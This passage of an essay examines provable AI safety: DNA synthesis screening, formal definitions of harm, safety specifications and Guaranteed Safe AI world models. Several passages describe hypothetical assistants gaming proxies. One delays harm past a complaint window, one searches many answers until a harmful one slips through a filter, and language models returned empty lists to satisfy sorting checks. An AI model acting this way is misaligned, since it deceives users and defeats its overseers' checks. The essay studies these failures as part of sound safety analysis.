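This rule has the same form as the property about computer credentials, and it refers to neither biology nor harm. Engineers have proved harder properties of software. The secure hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro want for dangerous actions could enforce the rule by checking the screener's digital signature on each job.

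The policy covers only buyers with federal funding, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may buy elsewhere. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses similar initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

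### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose a laboratory receives a synthesis machine and a proof that the machine cannot make anything on the list. The laboratory can run the proof through a checker in minutes. The critic asks how it could know that the proof applies to the machine it received. The machine's circuits might differ from the design because of a defect or a back door. To check, an inspector would need the full design and might have to take the machine apart, and giving people that much access creates security risks of its own.

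The critic is replying to a claim that proofs would let parties who barely trust one another check each other's systems. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which could be ratified only because each country could verify what the others were doing. Those countries relied on inspectors, satellites and seals, so the comparison supports the critic's conclusion that a guarantee about a physical machine has to come with continuing physical inspection. A proof could still make the inspectors' work easier, because they could use it to identify which parts of the machine have to match the design.

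Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate some of this. They propose protected factories, records of where a machine has been since it left the factory, and hardware designed to be easy to inspect. A machine that detects an intruder could destroy its cryptographic keys and any dangerous biological material. They note that an attacker could trigger this response on purpose to disable machines. They list all these ideas as research problems.

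A digital signature does not solve the problem either, because it shows only that a message came from something that holds a certain key, such as a chip inside the machine. The pumps and valves next to the chip could still differ from the ones in the design.

A DNA synthesis machine makes some errors even when it works as designed. If it adds each letter correctly 99.5% of the time, only about 78% of its 50-letter molecules will match the requested sequence. A proof about the control software therefore covers the sequence in the instructions, not the molecules produced. This part of the model gap is probably harmless, since a random error is much more likely to spoil a gene than to make it dangerous.

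For now, most of the risk comes from machines that have not been formally verified. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, points out in 王's report that the new American rules apply only to newly made machines, and that laboratories already have many older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines, but does not require it.

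## General-purpose assistants: specifying harm

A DNA screener can work from a list because it checks only one kind of thing. A general-purpose assistant answers questions and carries out tasks on any subject, from tax returns to failing marriages. Nobody can list its dangerous answers in advance, partly because an answer that helps one person can injure another. Dalrymple and colleagues think that a narrow definition of safety is often enough for a system with a single task, but that a general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm.

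The natural specification is

for every answer that the assistant gives, and every person whom the answer affects,
the answer does not harm that person

Proving this requires definitions of "affects", "person" and "harm". In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern note that the proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that stakeholders had asked for a definition. They also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who considers the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved ones. They still offer a definition, which Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, adopt in an appendix as a starting point.

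### An outcome below the default

The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. Some variables get their values from outside the model. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, an analyst replaces its equation with a chosen value, keeps the other equations the same and recalculates the results.

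Suppose someone with a sore knee asks an assistant what to do. A causal model of the case has one variable for the advice (rest or exercises), one for what the person then does, and one for the state of the knee a year later. The type of injury is an input from outside the model. Under the model's equations, this person follows advice, and this type of injury heals better with exercises. The assistant advised rest, and the knee is now stiff. When the analyst changes the advice to exercises and recalculates, the resulting state of the knee is better.

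Beckers and colleagues add a utility for each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a default utility, which represents how well off the person would normally be in that situation. In simplified form, an event harms someone if

1. the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default, and
2. some alternative event would have led to an outcome with a higher utility than the actual one.

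Say the stiff knee is worth 0.6 and the better one 0.8. If the default is 0.7, both conditions hold and the advice did harm. If the default is 0.5, the first condition fails and the advice did no harm, even though the advice and the injury are the same. Someone who expects an assistant to be as good as a physiotherapist might choose 0.7, while someone thinking of people who have nobody else to ask might choose 0.5.

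The result depends just as much on the utilities. If this person hates exercise so much that a year of it, even with a good knee, is worth only 0.55, the second condition fails and the advice to rest did no harm under either default. A proof checker could confirm all these results but couldn't help anyone choose the utilities.

The default also affects how much harm there is. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers measure harm as

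the default or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility

The advice did 0.1 of harm with a default of 0.7. Raising the default to 0.9 increased the harm to only 0.2, because the best alternative was worth 0.8.

Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, they would set the default as receiving a tip, so a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter. In much of Europe they would set the default as receiving no tip, so the same behaviour is harmless. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life can express this as a choice between two defaults. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default, and write that "reasonable people can disagree".

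This is an improvement over arguing about the word "harm" when judging one past event, because the parties can at least see where they differ. But a specification for an assistant needs a default, set in advance, for every situation anyone might ask about, and supplying those defaults is a large part of the problem the definition was supposed to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that applying the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

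### Choosing the alternatives

The second condition depends on which alternatives the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds unless it acts. Its manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, which has a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for a collision and 1 for escaping unhurt. The manufacturer's model contains two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing, and doing nothing would have been worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and claims that he would then have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. Both sides can use the definition to state their case precisely, but it doesn't determine which model to use.

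Simply comparing what happened with what would have happened also gives the wrong answer when there are two threats. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. By this comparison, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway. The full definition therefore allows the analyst to hold some facts fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. With that fact fixed, the man would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as harm.

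Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that this allows too much. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But the full definition lets an analyst hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so under that definition the officer harmed the soldier.

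Their own definition uses a default action in place of a default utility:

harm = utility if the agent had taken the default action − actual utility

or zero if this is negative. Take a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, its expected harm is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while that of treatment 1 is zero. A system that subtracts some multiple of expected harm from expected utility will choose treatment 1, as doctors do.

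Richens and colleagues consider objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, which include user ratings and nearly all the scores that developers use to train AI systems. They prove that, under mild conditions, for every such objective, circumstances can change so that a needlessly harmful action gets the best score, even if developers retrain the system. A specification of harm therefore needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise.

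They illustrate the difference with an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. If the assistant maximises her expected return, it multiplies her stake by 20, which can turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. If it penalises variable returns, it will shrink or cancel the investment, and will never choose a trade that adds $10 to every possible result. An assistant that avoids harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

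The method also gives usable answers in a narrow medical case, where the utility was a symptom score and taking no drug was an obvious default for comparison. Using a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the benefit.

The default action against which to measure harm isn't always obvious. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default when judging the drug's effect, but following the guidelines when judging a doctor who neglects a patient. They leave the choice to whoever applies the definition.

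The allergic patient also shows why "never harms" is too strong for a specification. Any useful medical advice will sometimes harm someone through bad luck, so a specification that allows such advice has to limit the expected harm or the probability of harm.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Expected harm depends on pairs of outcomes, one with the action and one without it, for the same person. Nobody can observe both. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply to definitions of this kind, show what follows with three options for treating latent tuberculosis. The numbers are invented:

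| Treatment | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent disease, and recovery with and without side effects. A perfect trial of strong antibiotics against no treatment would reveal the proportions in the table, but not which patients who developed resistance would otherwise have died. Strong antibiotics could be harming anywhere from a third to a half of patients. Two world models could therefore fit the results of every possible trial and still give different estimates of how much harm the treatment does. *Perspectives on harm in personalized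 medicine* raises the same objection and disputes that "first, do no harm" has a single mathematical translation.

In this example, if a patient's results under the three treatments are independent, a system that always switched to the treatment that harms fewer people would cycle through all three without ever settling on one. Strong antibiotics turn out better than no treatment for 58% of patients, weak antibiotics turn out better than strong ones for 58%, and no treatment turns out better than weak antibiotics for 69%.

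The circle arises partly because this rule counts a slight harm the same as a death. Scoring every treatment by its expected utility removes the circle. The method of Richens and colleagues would also remove it, provided the default action stays the same throughout, because each treatment then has a single score. But the scores depend on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of utilities that both respect the order of the outcomes. With one, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. With the other, the ranking is exactly reversed.

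An assistant with millions of users also needs a rule for combining harms to different people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of people who would have done better with another action. It points out that this rate can be high even when the chosen action is better on average. If financial advice earns 60% of users $100 each and costs the others $50 each, users gain $40 on average, but the harm rate is 40%. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probability, isn't always appropriate either.

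### Borderline cases and misleading truths

Even with a causal model and an agreed default, some cases have no clear answer. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree about whether some borderline cases count. For example, an assistant might tell an aspiring novelist that the book is bad, or help a sixteen-year-old write a letter to leave school. A formal definition has to classify each case as harm or not harm. With a default of 0.7, an outcome worth 0.699 can be harm while one worth 0.701 cannot, although nobody can measure outcomes in a person's life that precisely.

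A specification could allow for this by sorting answers into clearly harmful, clearly harmless and doubtful, and permitting only the clearly harmless ones. The edges of the doubtful group would still be vague, but mistakes there matter less if the group is wide. However, the assistant would refuse more questions, and people ask for advice most often when the right course is in doubt.

True statements that mislead are harder to deal with. Suppose an assistant reports that no patient in a trial of a new drug died, and leaves out that the trial had four patients. The statement is true, so it satisfies a rule against false statements. A stronger rule might be

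for every answer, and everyone who reads it,
the reader's beliefs are at least as accurate afterwards as before

This would catch the drug example, but it requires a model of what each reader already believes and will infer. The critic who compared provable safety with the Mars landing points out that a reader may also post the answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers don't know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph of an old flood becomes misinformation when somebody posts it as today's news, even if the assistant that supplied it labelled it correctly.

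### When a system optimises against a proxy

Developers usually avoid these problems by choosing a proxy they can measure. For an assistant's advice, the proxy might be that no user reports harm within a month, or that a second AI system, trained on people's judgements, rates the advice as harmless. Such a proxy may agree with people's judgements nearly all the time in ordinary use.

The agreement can break down once a system optimises for the proxy. This is known as Goodhart's law, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual informal version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. An assistant trained to avoid complaints within a month might learn to give advice whose harm takes two months to appear.

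Even a very accurate proxy for harm may not be enough when an assistant searches through many possible answers. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful answer in 10,000. It will almost certainly block a single harmful draft. But suppose a user wants to hear that it is fine to stop taking heart medicine, and the assistant searches for the answer that will please the user most. If it tries 100,000 versions of that answer, and the filter's mistakes are independent, about ten will get through. A proof that the assistant gives only answers that pass the filter would still be valid if it gave the user one of these.

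The language models that returned empty lists exploited weak sorting specifications in much the same way, but a person could spot this at once. An answer that exploits a flaw in a harm filter may look like good advice, which would make it harder to spot.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial remedy by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. This is better than telling a system to minimize a harm score, but it doesn't remove the pressure from the system's other goals. In the example, the assistant's goal is to please the user, not to improve its filter score, and the filter is an obstacle to that goal.

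### Which part of the model is a person?

A specification also has to refer to the things it protects. This is easy for a chess program, because the rules define the board and the pieces. The critic who imagined a program escaping its proof of halting asks how anyone would formally state that humans should not be killed, or even refer to a human.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. People care about things that exist in their picture of the world, such as friends and promises, and an AI system's world model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. If the model describes the world as atoms, somebody has to specify which arrangements of atoms are people. If a neural network learned the model, a person may be a pattern spread across thousands of unlabelled numbers.

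Simple definitions of a person include too much or too little. "Anything with human DNA" includes a blood sample, and "anything with a beating heart and a human shape" leaves out a patient on a heart-lung machine. Such a flaw could be dangerous in combination with Goodhart's law, since it might be easier for a system to change whether something counts as a person than to keep the person safe.

The sorting program did not have this problem because its list is inside the computer, and Signal did not have it because its keys are strings of bits. The cars had a mild form of it because they mostly needed to know where an object was. The definition of harm has the problem twice, because the utilities must also refer to whatever makes the person's life go well. The critic thinks an interpretable world model might make such references possible, but says nobody has one.

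### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that anyone must solve all of this at once. They rank safety specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state |
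| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

The safe following distance and the rule about computer credentials are at level 3. "Causes no harm" belongs at level 6 or 7 if people write it by hand. The higher levels are safer only if they work, so a good rule at level 3 may protect people better than a flawed one at level 6.

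Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should aim for. They are right that other approaches share this difficulty. Developers who train an assistant on people's ratings, for example, also rely on a proxy for harm, though they don't usually describe the result as a guarantee.

### Conservative conditions

One way to avoid defining harm is to find a condition that is easier to state and guarantees safety, even though many safe systems don't meet it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it.

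This condition could suit a system that searches for mathematical proofs, but an assistant is useful only because its answers influence people. Somebody who asks how to treat a burn wants the answer to affect what they do. The condition could instead forbid every influence except through the text of the answer. That would rule out breaking into a hospital's computers, but it would still allow harmful advice in the text.

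The strictest condition is to refuse every question, but whether even this is safe depends on the default against which harm is measured. Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether to call an ambulance, and the assistant declines to answer. Compared with having no assistant, the refusal does no harm. But if people have come to rely on assistants as they rely on an emergency line, the default is good advice, and the refusal may cause the person's death.

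Conservative conditions work better when developers also narrow the task. If an assistant only looks up drug doses, developers could require it to stay within the range that a medical authority has approved for a patient's age and weight. This level 3 requirement would prevent some deadly mistakes. But developers would need thousands of such rules to cover what people ask a general assistant, and would have none for the questions they didn't foresee.

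### Boundaries and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple has a more ambitious idea, which is to specify the absence of catastrophe and leave the rest of ethics for later. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published online in December 2022 under the name davidad, proposed having AI prevent disasters and perhaps carry out a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would give people time to work on the harder question of what they value. He has since noted that his research programme, Safeguarded AI, largely supersedes that draft.

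The plan depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ("Deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden.) *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes it in full. In plainer words, there is a set of measurable features of the future, which people can understand, such that

- if all of them stay near zero, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe, and
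- keeping them at zero is feasible with technology within reach of science.

His best candidates for the features are violations of boundaries, an idea that he takes from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. A boundary separates a living thing from its surroundings, as skin does. The mathematical version is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between inside and outside:

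P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Once an observer knows the state of a Markov blanket, learning about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. If an AI system could find the blankets around people, a specification could forbid it from breaking through them. This would also avoid part of the pointers problem, because the definition of a blanket uses patterns of influence and doesn't require a human concept.

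*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple on the limits of this approach, which could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's Markov blanket. This distinction is clear and avoids the need to specify health.

People would still have to choose which boundaries count, since cells, cats and companies have them too. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests that davidad mainly means those around humans, and to some degree those around animals, plants and perhaps institutions, and he agreed that this was roughly right. The rule also needs exceptions. Surgery and vaccination cross a boundary for the patient's good, but they have permission only if the patient consents, so someone has to define valid consent. Breathing also crosses other people's boundaries slightly. Philosophers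 have worked on rules of this kind since at least Robert Nozick in the 1970s but haven't settled the exceptions.

Defining harm as a boundary violation is least helpful for an assistant's advice. Words reach a person through the eyes and ears, which are the normal way across the boundary. If an assistant persuades someone to take a fatal dose of a drug, the person brings the drug across the boundary themselves. Counting persuasion as a violation would require a line between persuading and informing, and the misleading report of the drug trial shows how hard that line is to draw.

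That doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns the survival of humanity rather than harm to each individual, so bad medical advice to one person is outside its scope. But advice can also contribute to an existential catastrophe. People might gradually hand over control of their institutions because persuasive systems recommended it, without any system breaking through a boundary. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses doubt that any finite set of prohibitions would be enough. Nobody has shown whether such a set exists, so the hypothesis is still an open research question.

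### Learned components

A level 4 rule for an assistant would resemble the rule for a DNA machine that uses a learned danger score, but it would use a harm score for each answer instead. Networks have learned a lot about how people use words like "harm", and this kind of rule lets developers use that knowledge.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that learning what people want is difficult because most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose someone asks an assistant for cake recipes every day. They might not care about health, or they might care about it a great deal but have little self-control. Both explanations fit every request, but they imply different utilities, and therefore different answers to whether the hundredth recipe did harm.

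In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the AI play a game in which both want the same thing but only the human knows what it is. The AI does best by asking questions and accepting correction, which should prevent many of the mistakes an assistant makes by rushing to a conclusion. But the approach relies on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. A user who has been misled will give misleading corrections, and the game accounts for other people the answer might hurt only if the user cares about them.

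Another option is to forbid the assistant to give advice that it believes is harmful. This rule depends on the assistant's own definition of harm, which somebody has to extract from the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that extracting beliefs from a black-box model is difficult. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) supports them by proving, in a formal setting, that data on an AI's behaviour determine only approximately how much harm it believes its decisions cause.

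### Estimating the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, proposes to estimate the probability of harm when nobody can define it exactly. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the approach, a neural network learns many theories of the world and weights each by how well it explains the data. The system then calculates

P(harm | answer, data) = the sum over all theories T of P(T | data) × P(harm | answer, T)

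and blocks the answer if an upper bound on this probability is too high. With more computing time, the estimate should approach the exact result of the calculation.

Suppose a piece of advice has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory with a weight of 90%, and a 20% chance under a theory with a weight of 10%. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2%. If the limit is 1%, the assistant has to withhold the advice, even though the risk is below the limit under the leading theory. A more cautious version would use the worst theory that is still plausible, which puts the risk at 20%.

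This is the most promising of the four answers for a general-purpose assistant. It doesn't need a sharp line through the vague cases, since theories can differ on them and the estimate will reflect the difference. It also helps with Goodhart's law, because the theories should diverge in unfamiliar situations, which raises the estimate under the cautious version. A single learned filter may instead be wrong with high confidence in those situations.

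The formula still contains the word "harm", and the network has to learn what it means from some kind of data. If it learns from people's labels, one theory will be that harm is whatever the labellers mark as harmful. When a true but misleading statement fools the labellers into marking it as harmless, this theory predicts their label correctly, while a theory about real harm does not. More such data will strengthen the wrong theory, and more computing time will only bring the network's estimate closer to that theory.

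The developers could instead treat labels as imperfect evidence, but they would then have to specify how labellers err. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification might refer to how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. This is closer to what people mean by harm, but nobody has data from such a group, so any estimate of its judgements would depend on assumptions about what makes people wise.

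People also have to decide how much risk to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave this decision to collective deliberation. As with DNA orders, a tiny risk per answer adds up over many answers. To check whether an assistant had stayed within its risk limit, investigators would have to decide which answers had done harm, and they would again need defaults and utilities to do so.

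## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

Judging whether an action will do harm requires predicting its consequences. Programmers can leave these predictions implicit in the code, or let a neural network learn them in a form that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing them out as a separate world model that a proof can refer to. With a good enough model, a proof could cover a system's effects on people as well as its outputs.

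### The formal definition

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has four parts: a policy π, which chooses the system's actions, a world model m, a safety specification ψ and a verifier V. In symbols:

π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)
m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]
V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

A, O and S are the sets of possible actions, observations and world states, and Π and M are the sets of all policies and all world models. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X and P(X) is the set of its subsets. The star denotes a history of any length.

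The policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model supplies a set of probability distributions over what happens next, given a state and an action. The specification assigns a score, such as the probability of an injury, to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier calculates a range for that score, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the range falls within permitted limits.

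The world model supplies a set of probability distributions rather than a single one because some uncertainty, such as what a stranger will do next, has no agreed odds, unlike the roll of a fair die. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines past ten doorways, and someone may step out of any of them. The engineers believe that at full speed the chance of a collision at each doorway is somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5%, and that at walking pace it is at most 0.01%. If the score is the highest chance of any collision that the model allows, then

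full speed: 1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 ≈ 4.9%
walking pace: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 0.1%

With a limit of 1%, the verifier rejects the policy of driving at full speed and accepts walking pace.

The four lines of symbols don't refer to the actual hospital. If children play in the corridor and the true chance of a collision at walking pace is 2% per doorway, the robot still meets the formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in a prose version of the definition, which requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. No verifier can check that requirement, because a verifier receives only the policy and the model.

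Some world models can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model for translating a program from C into Rust needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. At the other extreme, they imagine a medical adviser that uses a model of the human body and a "climate agent" that uses a model of the climate to design geoengineering projects.

### Six levels of world model

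Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, like specifications, by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models they already trust |
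| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have checked in full |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A chatbot whose developers never wrote down what they assume about its users is at level 0. The sorting program comes close to level 5, because its specification concerns only lists and holds regardless of what happens outside the computer, as long as the computer works.

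Level 4 is for sound abstractions, which are simplified models that allow everything the detailed model allows. For example, a flood map that marks a whole field as possibly under water is sound if the river never spreads beyond the field. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because their examples include epidemic simulators, and nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from physics. By their own descriptions of the levels, level 3 would fit better.

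*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expects AI to do much of the modelling of complicated environments. A language model could write the world model as a program that experts can read, though the paper expects accuracy to be a challenge. A network could also learn the model from data, but many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. One system can combine levels of strictness, with a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it.

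Engineers also have to decide how much detail to include in the model. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. In an online debate about provable safety, Omohundro cited the accident as an example of the flawed engineering he wants to eliminate. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power. The proof is trivial if the model is a circuit diagram, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail, but it is impossibly long if the model is basic physics.

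Omohundro replied that engineers cannot prevent all physical failures but can limit their probability and the damage they do, for instance with an anchor that drops when the power fails. This is sensible, but the probability has to come from evidence about how often generators fail, and a proof can only assume that number and derive results from it.

### Proving things about the policy instead

Tegmark and Omohundro began by proposing distilled code, which doesn't need a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore treat extracting a readable policy and proving properties of it directly as an alternative to Guaranteed Safe AI. They think this may be easier where nobody can build a good enough world model.

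They also say it may be harder because a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They leave open which is easier in a given field.

Chess suits this argument unusually well because people invented its rules and those rules define the game completely. The hospital robot's policy could be one line, "drive slowly and stop if anything comes within two metres", but a model of everyone who might use the corridor would be very long.

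Verifying code distilled from a network can also require a world model. To prove that an extracted chess program never loses from a certain position, a prover needs the rules of chess, because they define losing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, people can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. A proof about what the distilled code does to other people will therefore need a world model as well.

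### Has the problem only moved?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* criticizes advocates of this framework for only moving the problem around. For the hospital robot, the question used to be whether it is safe, and now it is whether the 0.01% figure is right. An hour with the nurses, who know about the children, might improve safety more than a month spent on the proof. Hatfield-Dodds would do this kind of threat modelling directly.

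But moving a problem can make it easier. A threat model also contains assumptions about the world, and unless they are written down, it is hard to tell whether two engineers share them. Once someone has written down 0.01%, a nurse can object to it. The two activities also fit together, since the threats the nurses mention belong in the world model.

Dickson (2024), the critic who compared provable safety with the Mars landing, makes a more general argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and Dickson holds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the state of the world when the system starts. Dickson therefore expects guarantees only about rough approximations of how AI systems behave, over short periods.

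One commenter objected that the framework guarantees only a known limit on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. The verifier doesn't have to produce a proof, since a sampling method with a known error after a finite time can also give a strong guarantee. Dickson answered that a guarantee that left a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest, and that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would probably need almost as much modelling as one close to 100%.

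Dickson is probably right about pathogens, but some physical limits can be established without a detailed model of the environment. If a hospital robot weighs two kilograms and cannot exceed 1.4 metres per second, its kinetic energy is never more than about two joules.

### Is known physics enough?

Omohundro disputes Dickson's claim about physics. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The Standard Model describes the known particles and all the forces between them except gravity, which general relativity describes. Omohundro says experiments have thoroughly explored energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same argument for their level 4.

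A commenter offered to bet at long odds that some common experience depends on physics nobody understands. Nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts about turbulence or most manufacturing, so a conflict between theory and fact could go unnoticed. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and take many of their numbers from experiments. The commenter said that someone who knew the equations but had never seen water freeze could not predict the kinds of ice that form under pressure.

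Another commenter, who had worked on simulations of molecules, sided with Omohundro, arguing that when physicists simplify, they usually know what they are leaving out and why it doesn't matter. For example, calculations of water's freezing point leave out the gravity between molecules because it is far too weak to matter. But the commenter was inclined to share the doubts about formal verification, and mentioned that supercomputers could derive the properties of only about two nuclear particles directly from the theory, while an oxygen nucleus has sixteen.

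Omohundro seems to have the better case about the laws, but a proof about a machine also needs a limit on the error of every approximation used to get from particles to the machine. Physicists often have excellent evidence for such an approximation but no proof. Omohundro accepts this, and would add well-tested physical assumptions to a proof as axioms and watch for adversaries able to violate them. A level 4 model built this way would still depend partly on experiments.

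He also has an answer to the objection about initial conditions, which is that people can prove things about a system without simulating it. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys

m × acceleration = −k × x

where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. It follows that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes, and so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 100 newtons per metre and E is at most 2 joules, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever. The proof does not require anyone to know where the weight started or how fast it was moving, only that its energy was below the limit.

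The limit fails if somebody pushes the weight, so the proof must assume that nobody does. Another participant doubted that any such shortcut exists for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still impose limits on them and prove that they stay within those limits.

### Stated assumptions and free human behaviour

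Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that it applies to every safety method. Any method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. In other dangerous industries, developers have to list the assumptions behind their safety calculations, and regulators can challenge those assumptions.

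This is a good answer to people who would rely on intuition, but a less convincing one to people who test the real system. A month of trials in the hospital corridor would include the children even if no engineer had thought of them, while a proof covers only what is in the model. Writing assumptions down also does little about those that nobody knows they are making. The designers of the warning system at Thule could have published every assumption they were aware of and might still have left out the moon.

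They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. This may be true in the strict sense of "ensure", but people often have good reasons to trust something without a model. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can be dangerous in the way people who fear losing control of one usually imagine, by reliably carrying out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But such an AI could succeed with a model far too incomplete for a proof of safety. A burglar only has to know about one loose window, and can try another if the first turns out to be locked, while the owner has to know about every way into the house.

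The Guaranteed Safe AI paper is more persuasive on human behaviour. It argues that a model of people probably couldn't be both readable and highly accurate, since an accurate one would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. It proposes leaving people's choices open. The model contains a set of possible actions for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier must check that the specification holds for all of them.

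In the hospital, the set could contain every movement at up to three metres per second. If the robot needs half a second and 30 centimetres to stop, a person could cover 1.5 metres in that time. The robot must therefore start braking when anyone comes within 1.8 metres, or it could still be moving when they meet. This doesn't require a model of how people decide to move, and it holds for children at play as long as they run no faster than three metres per second. As with the self-driving cars, the drawback is that the robot would hardly move in a crowded corridor.

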